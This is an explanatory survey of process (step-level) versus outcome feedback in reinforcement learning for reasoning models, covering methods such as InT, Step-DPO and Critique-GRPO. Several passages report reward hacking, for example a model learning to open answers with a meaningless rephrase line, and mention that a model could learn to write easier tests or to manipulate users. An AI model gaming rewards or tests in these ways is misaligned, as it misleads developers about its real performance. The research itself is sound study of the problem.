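Here s is the text so far, a is the new step, π is the model in training, and Q^π is π's chance of reaching the right answer after that step. A^μ is the progress the step makes for a second model, the prover μ, and α sets how much this progress counts. If the prover were the same as the model in training, A^μ would add nothing, because ordinary outcome training already estimates it.

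A very strong prover is no use either. It would get Ana's change right even after the bad multiplication, so its success rate would be almost the same after a good step as after a bad one. A very weak prover would fail after both. Setlur and colleagues found that a "best-of-K" prover, which makes K attempts and succeeds if any of them does, can be a useful compromise. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ. If a step raises q from 0.1 to 0.3, the prover's chance with K = 4 rises from 0.34 to 0.76, a larger increase than in q itself. With K = 32, it rises only from 0.97 to nearly 1.

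Adding progress rewards gave more than 7% higher accuracy than outcome rewards alone in reinforcement learning on competition mathematics with Google's 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma models. The models trained with progress rewards also matched the accuracy of the outcome-trained models with about a sixth of the training data. The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both sizes, although the models in training soon outperformed it.

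When Setlur and colleagues rewarded the prover's chance of success instead of the increase in that chance, the model learned to open its answers with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". A capable prover is likely to succeed both before and after that line, so the line received a high reward even though it made no progress.

Progress rewards don't help with tasks where nobody knows the right answer, because measuring the chance of success requires a way to recognise success. They also don't measure whether a step is true, so a false step that helps the prover earns reward. Setlur and colleagues accept this because a model may need some wrong or repetitive steps to reach an answer.

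### Reward models that reason first

An ordinary process reward model scores a step immediately, while a generative one first writes an analysis of the step. It can therefore identify "Happy Birthday" as an irrelevant first step in a solution. Cheng and colleagues suggested using generative models to remedy the empty replies but didn't test this.

*StepWiser* trains such a judge with reinforcement learning. The judge reasons about each step, gives a verdict, and earns reward when the verdict matches a label from sampled continuations. The labels still depend on final answers, so the judge can learn from errors in the labels, but a developer can read its reasoning when a score looks wrong. On Hard2Verify, GPT-5 did far better than the leading conventional process reward model, which suggests that reasoning helps. But GPT-5 is also far larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of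 reasoning.

### DeepSeek's objections

DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing R1 and gave them up. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists them among its "unsuccessful attempts" and gives three reasons. First, steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Second, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, since models may label steps badly and people can't label enough of them. Third, a learned reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes extra computing power and complicates the whole process. The paper gives no figures for the failed attempts and says they don't show that the approach can't work.

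Besides objecting to step feedback, DeepSeek refused to use learned models to score final answers in reasoning tasks, because it had seen models exploit those scorers too during large-scale training. Instead, it used fixed rules that compare an answer with the known one or run a program against tests. So its decision was at least as much about learned graders as about steps. DeepSeek also accepted that process reward models are good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search.

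Later work has answered the first objection fairly well. *StepWiser* divides traces by purpose instead of by line breaks, and PRIME scores tokens, so it needs no definition of a step. As for the second objection, judges have become much better, but using them throughout training would be expensive. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained purely by reinforcement learning, made about 5.3 million attempts at problems. The three judges in *Reasoning Jury* together cost 6 cents per solution, so judging all those attempts would cost roughly $320,000, and more if the traces were longer.

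The third objection has held up best. PURE delayed the hacking but didn't prevent it until the model also got some reward for correct final answers. PRIME keeps training its reward model on new attempts as the language model changes, but it also relies on known answers throughout. "Inevitably" seems about right for a fixed reward model used alone, but it's too strong for one used with a reliable answer check.

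### Use in 2026 and outside mathematics

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey from August 2026, gives learned reward models a supporting role, in which they can add partial credit or step-level feedback where outcome checks are too sparse. It also describes newer reward models that handle both open-ended and checkable tasks, and some that use extra reasoning only when a comparison is uncertain. Research on scoring steps still relies heavily on mathematics. For example, *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, from June 2026, trains on Math-Shepherd and PRM800K, two mathematics datasets from 2023.

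Programming offers another way to get step feedback, because a developer can run unfinished work. Yu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Through Execution*, built a system in which a model proposes a strategy, writes the code, runs it against tests and then criticises its own attempt in light of the results. Each attempt counts as a step, with the score:

q = α × (self-critique score) + β × (execution score), where α + β = 1

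The execution score covers speed and complexity as well as correctness, so a slow sorting method that passes every test can still be improved to score higher. The system keeps the highest-scoring attempts and builds on them. Across five models and three benchmarks, it raised the share of problems solved by 26.9% on average, without a separately trained reward model or changes to any weights.

Yu and colleagues argue that execution results prevent reward hacking, because a flattering self-critique can't make a failing program pass. This only works if the tests measure quality well, and they acknowledge that the tests the model wrote itself in one setting don't always do so. Their system also uses the scores only to search for good programs, so it never faced the training pressure that broke Cheng and colleagues' runs. An agent trained on the same scores could learn to write easier tests.

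DeepSeek also gave R1's reasoning some supervision. One reward measured the share of words in the trace that were in the intended language, because the model tended to mix Chinese and English. This made traces easier to read but slightly reduced performance. For safety, a separate reward model, trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, judged the whole response, including the reasoning. Neither reward identifies a particular step, but both can penalise a trace for something other than a mistake. For helpfulness, DeepSeek scored only the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning.

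## Training on a corrected step

A low score pushes a model away from the step it wrote but doesn't supply a better one. Suppose that, at step 2 of the pen problem, a model writes "4 × 3 = £12" 90% of the time, the correct "4 × 2 = £8" 0.1% of the time, and other mistakes 9.9% of the time. If training eliminated the £12 step and left the other options in the same proportions, the model would write the correct step only 1% of the time. Further low scores could rule out the other mistakes one by one, but the model would have a good step to learn from only when it happened to write one.

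The alternative is to put "4 × 2 = £8" into the training data. The methods below differ mainly in who or what produces that line.

### Replacing the first error

The full version of InT (short for intervention training), which Yang and colleagues developed, has six stages:

1. The model attempts a problem and gets the wrong answer.
2. The same model reads its attempt alongside a reference solution and looks for the first factual or logical error that later steps don't correct.
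3. It writes one step to replace the error. The step must not contain the final answer, and it should read as if the model had thought of it while solving the problem.
4. The researchers put the replacement after the correct steps and have the model continue 32 times. They discard the replacement if no continuation reaches the right answer.
5. They fine-tune the model on the correct steps and the replacement, but not on the continuation.
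6. They run ordinary reinforcement learning with rewards for final answers.

They began with about 4,500 problems that were very hard for their model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and roughly three-quarters dropped out at stage 4.

A sample in the paper shows how much help a replacement can give. The problem is to find the smallest possible number of different blocks of 2,025 consecutive terms in a sequence of integers that never settles into a repeating pattern. The model had wrongly concluded that this number must be infinite. In its replacement, it suggested a sequence of 0s and 1s that has exactly k + 1 different blocks of length k. That formula gives the answer, 2,026, when k is 2,025, yet the replacement passed the model's own check for giving away the answer. The check therefore seems to catch little more than the number itself.

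Yang and colleagues tested replacements on 334 problems that the model had failed 128 times in a row.

| What the model continued from | Success rate | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.0984% | 40 |
| The correct steps before the error | 0.0726% | 31 |
| The correct steps and the original error | 0.0713% | 29 |
| The correct steps and a replacement written without the reference solution | 0.171% | 47 |
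| The correct steps and a replacement written with it | 1.56% | 80 |
| The same, but with a 30-billion-parameter model writing the replacement | 2.87% | 101 |

Cutting the trace just before the error and retrying from there worked no better than continuing from the error. Replacing the wrong step with a corrected one raised the success rate about 22-fold, but only when the model had the reference solution. Even then, more than 98% of continuations failed.

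The two columns don't quite fit the 32 continuations per problem that the paper reports, since 29 problems with one success each would already give a rate of 0.27%. They would roughly fit 128 continuations per problem.

On somewhat easier problems, locating the error was useful by itself. In an earlier version of the experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 235 problems. The smaller model solved 98 of them when it started again from the question, 120 when it resampled from just before the error, and 145 when it continued from Gemini's replacement step.

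### How much InT adds to reinforcement learning

Yang and colleagues then compared the trained models on four sets of new competition problems, including 40 from IMO-AnswerBench, a collection of olympiad-level questions.

| Training | IMO-AnswerBench | Average of the four test sets | Training problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7% | 25.1% | 5.5% |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) alone | 23.5% | 32.0% | 13.5% |
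| RL with hints | 16.9% | 29.9% | 23.1% |
| Fine-tuning on reference solutions, then RL | 11.6% | 21.2% | 19.1% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's full rewrites, then RL | 15.5% | 28.7% | 23.2% |
| InT, then RL | 25.6% | 34.9% | 28.8% |

InT and reinforcement learning together gained about 14 points on IMO-AnswerBench, while reinforcement learning alone gained nearly 12. The difference is less than one problem out of 40. Averaged over the four test sets, InT's lead over reinforcement learning alone is 3 points. The paper reports a wider gap, 33.7% to 28.3%, because its average also includes the training problems, on which InT more than doubled the score of reinforcement learning alone. InT clearly helps a model learn from problems it would otherwise keep failing, but much less of the benefit carries over to new problems. The paper doesn't compare InT with a process reward model because Yang and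 colleagues found no good one for the Qwen3 models.

Fine-tuning the model on whole reference solutions made it worse on the test sets. Yang and colleagues think this is because the solutions are written so differently from the model's own reasoning that learning to imitate them disrupts that reasoning. InT replaces much less text, typically under 200 tokens in traces that average nearly 7,000.

Yang and colleagues also tested which parts of a corrected trace to train on, using another set of 235 problems. Fine-tuning on the correct steps and the replacement let the model solve 202 at least once. Leaving out the correct steps reduced this to 162, perhaps because the model then opened its solutions differently and never reached the point where the replacement applied. Adding the successful continuation reduced it to 111. They suggest that copying a full solution narrows the range of approaches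 the model tries.

### Choosing between two next steps

InT's training text contains the good step but not the bad one. Preference training uses both. The usual version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), takes a preferred and a rejected answer to the same question and makes the first more likely relative to the second. If the rejected answer is Ana's whole trace, DPO also penalises her sound first step. Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, therefore kept the correct steps fixed and compared only what comes next:

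L = −ln σ( β [ ln(π(w) / π₀(w)) − ln(π(l) / π₀(l)) ] )

Here w is the better step and l is the worse one. π is the probability that the model being trained gives a step after the question and the correct steps, and π₀ is the same probability for a frozen copy of the original model. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model moves from the frozen copy.

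Suppose the frozen copy gives "4 × 2 = £8" a probability of 0.2 and "4 × 3 = £12" a probability of 0.6. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. If training changes the probabilities to 0.4 and 0.3, the loss with β = 0.4 falls to about 0.45. But probabilities of 0.1 and 0.075 would give the same loss, even though the right step would be less likely than before training. The loss falls when the right step's ratio grows relative to the wrong step's, so a lower loss doesn't guarantee that the model will write the right step more often.

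Step-DPO gets its corrected steps from the model itself, so nobody has to write them. A person or GPT-4 finds the first error in a failed solution, and the model generates several continuations from just before it. If a continuation reaches the right answer and a further check finds its first step sound, that step becomes the preferred step. This works only if the model sometimes succeeds. On InT's 334 problems, the model succeeded from that point 0.0726% of the time, so it would need about 1,400 continuations for each success.

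Training on 10,000 pairs raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 54.8% to 55.8%, and a 72-billion-parameter model's score from 61.7% to 64.7%. With half as many pairs, the larger model reached 64.1%, compared with 62.5% for DPO on whole answers. Lai and colleagues also tried having GPT-4 write the better steps, but the smaller model then reached only 55.1%. The difference is small but consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that models learn best from text close to their own.

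Other researchers have found smaller benefits. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Step-DPO*, got gains of around 1 point from Step-DPO, and a few losses. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) tested Step-DPO on seven models and four sets of problems. One model specialised for mathematics gained 4.8 points on average, but Qwen3-8B gained nothing and Qwen2.5-14B lost 0.1.

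Xu and colleagues' own method trains on every step of a right and a wrong solution, and weights each step using a process reward model. To train the reward model, they label every step 1 if the solution's final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Ana's correct first step would therefore get a 0 in her failed attempt, and the reward model would have to learn the step's value from other attempts that start the same way. Despite these crude labels, the method beat Step-DPO on all four models they tested, usually by 0.5 to 3 points. It needs only final answers, so it avoids the work of finding errors.

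Step-DPO teaches a model to avoid a mistake, but not what to do after making one. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning* adds a second stage that teaches the model to recover. The bad step stays in the text, and the model learns to flag and fix it rather than continue from it. After "4 × 3 = £12", the preferred continuation might be "Wait, that's wrong. 4 × 2 = £8", and the rejected one would be "20 − 12 = £8 change".

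Together, the two stages raised accuracy on MATH by an average of 1.1 points over the original models, or 1.4 when GPT-4o added an explanation of each error. Spotting more errors didn't necessarily help. Two earlier methods flagged about half of a Llama model's wrong steps and scored under 49% on MATH, while this method flagged about a third and scored 51% to 52%. A model that corrects itself too readily may often change steps that were right.

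*Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) collects new pairs as the model changes, since old pairs may show mistakes it no longer makes. *SteadyThought* (2026) compares continuations from a promising idea to teach the model to pursue the idea instead of abandoning it. *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains models that search for information, added pairs by giving the model a critic's feedback and restarting it from the last sound step. This increased the number of pairs from 15,877 to 20,567, but the paper lists it as a failed strategy.

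### Learning from written critiques

A written critique can explain a mistake without supplying the corrected step. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied a 7-billion-parameter model in *Critique-GRPO* that had stopped improving under outcome rewards. It failed all four of its attempts at 29% of the training questions. When they told it only that its answers were incorrect and asked it to revise them, it solved 7.05% of those questions. Also giving it the right answer made no real difference (6.88%). With a critique that went through the solution step by step, it solved 55.37%.

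These revisions affect only one conversation, so Zhang and colleagues used them to change the weights as well. When every attempt at a question failed, they had the model revise its attempts using critiques. They then trained it on some of the revised answers as if it had seen only the question, and rewarded those answers if they were right. The model thus learned to give the better answer without seeing a critique first. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) uses the same principle, with the model that has read the feedback acting as a teacher for the model that hasn't.

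Critique-GRPO relies only partly on feedback about individual steps. The critique refers to particular steps and guides what the model tries next, but the reward depends on the whole answer.

Across eight sets of mathematics, science and general questions, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 42.7% with the better of two outcome-only methods and 47.1% with step-by-step critiques. It averaged 44.6% with critiques that said only that the answer was incorrect. Those critiques contain no more information than a reward of 0, so almost half of the gain must come from the chance to revise and from other changes to the training. When Zhang and colleagues added those changes one at a time, critiques and a random revised answer contributed 0.6 points, while giving extra weight to words in the revised answers that the model had rated unlikely contributed 3.1.

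Critique-GRPO's emphasis on unlikely words may be compatible with InT's results, although the two seem to conflict. InT does well by staying close to what the model would have written anyway. In Critique-GRPO, the model writes the whole revised answer itself, so even the unlikely words are ones it can produce with some help.

Qwen3-8B averaged 68.1% when it trained on its own critiques and 68.3% when it trained on critiques from GPT-4o, as in the main experiment. Both were above the 64.5% from outcome rewards. This suggests that the gain didn't come simply from learning from a stronger model.

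Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model to imitate critiques gave an average of 34.8%, and fine-tuning it on correct revised answers gave 35.2%. Both are well below the result for outcome rewards.

Zhang and colleagues also report beating PRIME, which scores individual tokens, with less than a tenth of its training questions. They took PRIME's results from another paper, including a score of 18.2% on GPQA, a four-option science test where guessing would score 25%. The two evaluations may have marked answers differently, so the comparison isn't reliable.

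### When there is no reference solution

The methods need different information, and each suits a different level of difficulty.

| Method | What it needs | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| InT | A worked solution and the final answer | The model almost never succeeds, even from a correct start |
| Step-DPO | The final answer and someone to find the first error | The model sometimes succeeds from just before the error |
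| Full-Step-DPO | The final answer | The model produces both right and wrong solutions |
| Critique-GRPO | A critic, and a way to judge the revised answer | The model's first attempts all fail, but it can use advice |

If a problem has no worked solution, a stronger model may be able to write one, as Gemini did for some of Yang and colleagues' training problems. Otherwise, a developer who knows the final answer can use Step-DPO or critiques. InT's replacements worked better than no replacement even when they were written without a reference solution, but a developer would still need the final answer to discard the useless ones. Very small models are a poor choice for this work because those with fewer than 4 billion parameters are unreliable at checking their own reasoning, according to *Reason, Reward, Refine* (2026).

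In programming, tests can stand in for a known answer. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a critic for code by running the programs, without human-written example critiques. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes CausalFlow, a system for agents, which act over many steps. CausalFlow changes individual steps to find the one that caused a failure, then turns the wrong and corrected versions of that step into a training pair.

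Judging a critic only by the answer that follows its critique can make it too cautious. In experiments for *Critique-RL* (2025), critics trained this way encouraged the model they were critiquing to keep its original answer. That advice is usually safe when most answers are already right, but it doesn't help correct the wrong ones.

Some tasks, such as writing a legal argument or a policy proposal, may have no answer key or test to check the result against. Critique-GRPO has a version in which the critic's verdict also sets the reward, so it could in principle train models on such tasks. But the critic in that version is a learned grader, the kind DeepSeek avoided because models exploited it. Zhang and colleagues evaluated their models only on questions with known answers, so their results don't show how well the critic's corrections would work on tasks without them.

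## Testing whether step feedback beats outcome feedback

Step feedback has done well in several experiments, but it often came with help that outcome feedback lacked. In InT, for example, the model that wrote the corrected step could read a worked solution, while ordinary reinforcement learning used only the final answer. So some of InT's lead may come from the worked solution rather than from correcting a particular step.

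### What a fair comparison holds equal

A fair comparison starts both methods from the same model and gives them the same problems and labelling budget. With an answer key, a program can check a million final answers for almost nothing, whereas step labels require human work or a good judge model. A fair test of 1,000 solutions with step labels therefore compares them with as many outcome labels as the same money would buy.

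Both methods should also get the same amount of computing. Sampling eight continuations after each step of a ten-step solution takes about as much computing as 40 full attempts, if the continuations average half the length of the solution. The model trained on outcomes should then get 40 extra attempts.

Information is harder to equalise, because a step label always shows where the error is and an outcome label doesn't. The comparison is meant to test that advantage. But the person or model giving the feedback should know the same things in both cases. If the corrector of Ana's step 2 has read a solution saying that the pens cost £8, the outcome method should be able to use that solution too.

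Which kind of feedback does better can also depend on what a study measures. Most studies count correct answers. Fewer count how many of those correct answers come from correct reasoning, which would catch a trace that misreads the price of the pens, gets £12 and reports it as the change. Fewer still test the model on a new kind of task.

### School mathematics in 2022

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first thorough comparison of step and outcome feedback in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They used a 70-billion-parameter model at DeepMind and school word problems from GSM8K. In the purest outcome method, they trained the model on its own solutions that had reached the right answer. At the other extreme, they trained it to imitate solutions written by people.

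Imitation gives the model reasoning to copy, but nobody marks the steps it writes itself. The researchers therefore also trained two reward models, one on final answers and the other on 1,560 solutions in which people had marked the first major mistake. In the reinforcement learning runs that used a reward model, the answering model sampled 96 solutions or next steps at a time and learned from the one with the highest score.

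The table gives the share of final answers that were wrong and the share of right answers with at least one wrong step. Each system chose from 96 solutions per problem.

| Training | Chosen by | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with right answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own solutions with right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
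| Own solutions preferred by the outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions, then the outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then the step reward model | Step reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The models in the first two rows gave almost the same number of wrong answers, although the outcome method needed only a few tokens of human labelling per problem and imitation needed hundreds. The quality of their reasoning differed much more. The percentages in the last column are noisy because they come from 200 right answers per model and the two raters often disagreed. Still, imitation had a lower rate of reasoning errors, whether counting only errors that both raters saw (4.8% against 7.9%) or those that either saw (18.0% against 31.7%).

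The last two rows come closest to testing step labels directly, and their results are nearly the same. Uesato and colleagues found a likely reason, which is that the outcome reward model's scores agreed with human labels of the steps more often (85%) than with the outcome labels it had trained on (77%). It may be easier for a model to recognise a bad step than to work out the answer. The step reward model also started from the outcome reward model's weights, which would make the two more alike.

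Uesato and colleagues warned that this might not hold outside mathematics. In mathematics, a false step seldom leads to a right answer, but a model rewarded for user satisfaction could raise its score by manipulating people. On pre-algebra problems from another dataset, all their models got 60% to 70% wrong, with no noticeable trend by type of supervision.

### Choosing among sampled answers

Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison a year later with a stronger model, harder problems and far more step labels. Their reward model trained on step labels chose among finished attempts at 500 problems from MATH, and its choice was correct for 78.2% of them. They did not use it to train the model that wrote the attempts. The result therefore shows that step labels can produce a reward model that is good at picking correct solutions, but not that rewarding steps makes a model reason better.

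The main comparison was not controlled, because the two reward models learned from different sets of solutions. The outcome reward model learned from 100 random solutions per problem, about ten times as many solutions as the step reward model. The step reward model learned mostly from convincing wrong solutions. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than taking the most common answer. The step reward model beat both, by a margin that grew with the number of attempts.

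Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment to remove these differences. They took models pretrained with about 200 times less computing and had their large step reward model act as the labeller. Three sets of small reward models learned from identical solutions with different labels:

- the large model's judgement of each step
- the large model's judgement of the whole solution
- a check of the final answer

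Step labels worked better than either judging whole solutions or checking final answers at every dataset size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. The comparison with whole-solution judgements is the most informative, because the same large model produced both kinds of label and the step labels added only the location of the error. Judging whole solutions also worked better than checking final answers, since the large model could reject a right answer reached by bad reasoning. These results are good evidence that knowing where the error is helps when labels are equally plentiful, but they don't show whether step labels are worth the cost when people have to write them.

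The large step reward model also did better on 234 questions from recent American science and mathematics exams. It chose a correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for choosing the most common answer. These exams were new, but their physics and calculus questions are fairly close to competition mathematics.

Step feedback loses its lead outside mathematics. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of reward model from the same base models. Two judged steps and two judged outcomes, and one of each pair wrote an analysis before scoring. Of the two that scored immediately, the step model chose better answers in mathematics, where it had human labels, but the two were about equal across 14 subjects, including law and health. The outcome model that wrote an analysis first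 performed best overall.

One explanation is label quality, because a language model had labelled the steps outside mathematics. When Lee and colleagues added random errors to the mathematics labels, the step model that scored immediately got much worse. Another explanation is the length of the solutions. A judge that is right about each sound step 99% of the time, independently, will pass a sound ten-step solution about 90% of the time, but a sound 154-step solution only about 21% of the time.

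The step judges also learned to treat everything after the first error as wrong. The judges did particularly badly on solutions that contain a wrong step but end in the right answer, which made up 15.3% of one mathematics benchmark. Whether that is a fault depends on the measure. A judge should pass a solution in which the model corrected its own mistake, but a teacher would want a solution rejected if two mistakes cancelled out.

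The comparison between the two judges that wrote an analysis was less even. The step judge had about 94,000 training examples and the outcome judge about 172,000, because a filter had removed many of the long solutions. But loosening the filter didn't noticeably help.

### Training the model that answers

Other experiments used step rewards to train the answering model itself. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025), a survey, reports that DeepSeek's paper introducing GRPO found step rewards better than outcome rewards on difficult mathematics. DeepSeek later dropped process reward models when training R1.

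A more recent test appears to show a clear advantage for step rewards. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model on GSM8K using five mixtures of step and outcome rewards, with all other settings the same. The step reward was the share of the model's calculations that matched those in a reference solution, with a penalty for very long answers. For some of the models, they also assessed the reasoning on 45 questions.

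| Reward | Right answers | Logically valid traces |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 33.1% | 56% |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% |
| 10% step, 90% outcome | 49.3% | – |
| 50% step, 50% outcome | 57.4% | – |
| 90% step, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% |
| Step only | 63.7% | 22% |

Step rewards raised accuracy by 10 percentage points over outcome rewards, but the step reward used every intermediate figure in the reference solution, while the outcome reward used only the last one. The experiment therefore shows that a very small model learns more from a worked solution than from an answer. Showing that rewarding steps is the best way to use those solutions would require another comparison, such as with fine-tuning on them.

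The last column is the reverse of what Uesato and colleagues found. With step rewards alone, 10 of the 45 traces were valid, compared with 18 for outcome rewards. According to the abstract, step rewards produced more valid reasoning, but the paper's results contradict this. Palandye and colleagues describe long traces that repeat steps or contradict themselves. A reward for matching individual calculations doesn't require the calculations to fit together. Adding a 10% outcome reward lowered accuracy by less than 3 points, and 27 of the 45 traces were valid. With so few questions, the exact figures could easily change.

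*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) also supports combining step and outcome feedback. It varied how much weight the reward gave to matching a reference trace in logic problems. When the reward depended on outcomes alone, performance fell below the pretrained model's on abductive problems, which involve working back from observations to an explanation. Giving the trace a 20% weight was enough to reverse the decline. Here too, the step reward was based on reference reasoning.

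### What the theory can and can't settle

An outcome label looks much less informative than a set of step labels, but with enough varied traces a learner can work out a lot from outcomes. Suppose a task has two steps. The first can be A or B and the second X or Y, and the average rewards are as follows:

| | Then X | Then Y |
|---|---|---|
| **First A** | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| **First B** | 0.7 | 0.3 |

A is worth 0.3 more than B whichever step comes next, so the totals reveal the better first step without anyone scoring it.

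Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, turned this idea into a theorem. They assume that the total reward of a trace is the sum of unseen step rewards. Given a fixed collection of traces and their totals, they fit a reward to each step so that the fitted rewards add up to the totals as closely as possible. Any method designed for step rewards can then use the fitted ones. For a policy π, meaning a rule for choosing the next step, the error is at most

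|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ c · H^(3/2) · √( C · ln(M / δ) / n )

J(π) is the policy's true average reward, and Ĵ(π) is its average under the fitted rewards. H is the number of steps (the horizon), n is the number of traces, M is the number of candidate reward functions, δ is the chance that the bound fails, and c is a constant. If the other terms stay fixed, the number of traces needed for the same guarantee grows with the cube of H, so doubling the number of steps requires eight times as many traces. Outcome supervision is no harder "up to polynomial factors in the horizon" in the sense that this growth is polynomial, not exponential.

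The important assumption concerns C, the coverage. For each situation and action, we divide how often the new policy takes that action there by how often the policy that produced the data did. C is the largest of these ratios. If the data never include a good action that the new policy takes, C is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

In the example, coverage is easy because A and B lead to the same situation, so the learner can see X and Y after either one. For a language model, the situation is usually the whole text so far, so writing A and writing B lead to different situations. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that when each token is an action, C essentially becomes a ratio between the probabilities of whole traces. If a better model is twice as likely to make the right choice at each of 20 steps, that ratio is 2²⁰, or about a million.

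The theorem still holds in that case, but it requires an impractical number of traces. Step labels have the same coverage problem in the worst case, so this doesn't prove that they are better. Still, a developer can't use the theorem to choose between step and outcome labels for an ordinary language model.

Jia and colleagues suggest that any practical advantage of step supervision probably comes from limitations of current algorithms. That is plausible, since GRPO doesn't fit a reward to each step. Their theorem also covers only earning a high total reward. A trace that reaches the right change for Ana by misreading the price has a perfect outcome, and fitting step rewards to that outcome won't reliably expose the misreading.

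The follow-up paper *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studied a learner that gathers its own attempts. Under a similar coverage condition, outcomes are again almost as good as step rewards. But outcomes are not enough in general. The paper also constructed a family of two-step problems in which the number of attempts needed grows roughly with d² for a learner with step rewards, but exponentially with d for a learner with only outcomes, where d is the number of features that determine the reward.

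### Step judgements learned from outcomes

Outcome labels can also train a model to judge steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, September 2026) does this with a method called TIPS. The trained model reads someone else's solution, reasons about it, labels each step right or wrong, and predicts whether the final answer is right. It earns a reward of 1 if that prediction is correct and 0 otherwise, so the step labels never affect the reward directly.

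Training on only 3,200 labelled solutions raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 thinking model's score from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution. A 72-billion-parameter process reward model scored 78.3, and a 7-billion-parameter one trained on PRM800K's human labels scored 56.5. ProcessBench is now fairly easy, and the Qwen3 model might do much worse on the olympiad proofs in Hard2Verify.

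Fan and colleagues explain the result with a bound from information theory:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P) − H(D | Y, R)

R is the model's internal representation of the solution before it starts reasoning, Z is its written reasoning, Y is the true step labels, and D is the true outcome. The left side is how much Z reveals about the step labels beyond what R does. H(D | R) is the uncertainty about the outcome before reasoning, P is the judge's error rate on outcomes, H_b(P) is the uncertainty that corresponds to that error rate, and H(D | Y, R) is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if the step labels were also known.

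If the outcome is initially equally likely to be right or wrong (1 bit of uncertainty), the judge is wrong 10% of the time, and the step labels fully determine the outcome, the bound is 1 − 0.47 − 0, or about 0.53 bits. Reasoning that revealed only that there is a mistake somewhere could satisfy this bound, whereas picking out one step from ten equally likely ones takes about 3.3 bits. The bound shows why judging outcomes and judging steps are related, but the evidence that TIPS can locate errors comes from the experiments.

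The same formula suggests that the method should fail if the outcome is obvious at first glance, if training doesn't make the judge better at predicting it, or if the steps don't largely determine it. Fan and colleagues add that the model must already be able to reason step by step. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly got better at predicting outcomes, but its ability to find errors peaked early and then declined. When a Qwen3 model had to output its labels without reasoning first, it gained 0.7 points on ProcessBench instead of 13.9.

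Better problem-solving doesn't seem to explain the gains in finding errors. The same Qwen3 model scored 62.8 on ProcessBench after ordinary outcome training for solving problems and 77.7 after TIPS. But finding errors more accurately did little for choosing answers. Given eight solutions per problem, the thinking model chose a correct one 72.8% of the time before training and 73.3% after. Fan and colleagues didn't train a solver on the judge's step labels, so they haven't shown that this step feedback would beat outcome rewards.

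### Long agent tasks

Choosing between step and outcome feedback is harder for agents, because their steps matter more and are more difficult to judge. Fan and colleagues also trained judges on 2,905 records of agents searching for information, calling tools and dealing with customers. The thinking model's accuracy at finding the first error rose from 43.7% to 49.1%, a much smaller gain than in mathematics. If an agent fails only because it never opened the right file, the judge has no bad step to find.

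Sampling may not help either. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) points out that methods that estimate the chance of success from each step need many attempts from the same starting point, but a robot can't be reset at will. An agent that has already sent an email or made a payment has the same problem unless the developer can copy the whole environment.

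These obstacles make it hard to get good step feedback for agents, but they don't show that outcome feedback works better. A single reward at the end of a task with hundreds of actions reveals little about what went wrong, so accurate step feedback could be especially valuable for such tasks.

### Which feedback suits which task

The case for step feedback is strongest on problems the model never solves, because outcome rewards give it nothing to learn from. Outcome rewards teach little even when the model occasionally succeeds. If 95% of attempts fail, learning that another one failed provides less than a tenth of a bit of information. A corrected step, like those used in InT, can show the model how to continue. InT also beat fine-tuning on the same worked solutions, which suggests that its advantage didn't come only from the extra information in those solutions.

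Outcome feedback is the sensible default for tasks with reliable, checkable answers. It requires few resources, is harder to exploit than a learned judge, and often achieves similar accuracy to step feedback in the fairest comparisons. Step feedback is worth adding when the reasoning is part of the product, as in tutoring, or when a small amount of it speeds up training. Cheng and colleagues got their best results by combining the two kinds of feedback, and Palandye and colleagues got their most coherent reasoning the same way. Developers should measure the reasoning separately, because it can get worse even as answer scores rise.

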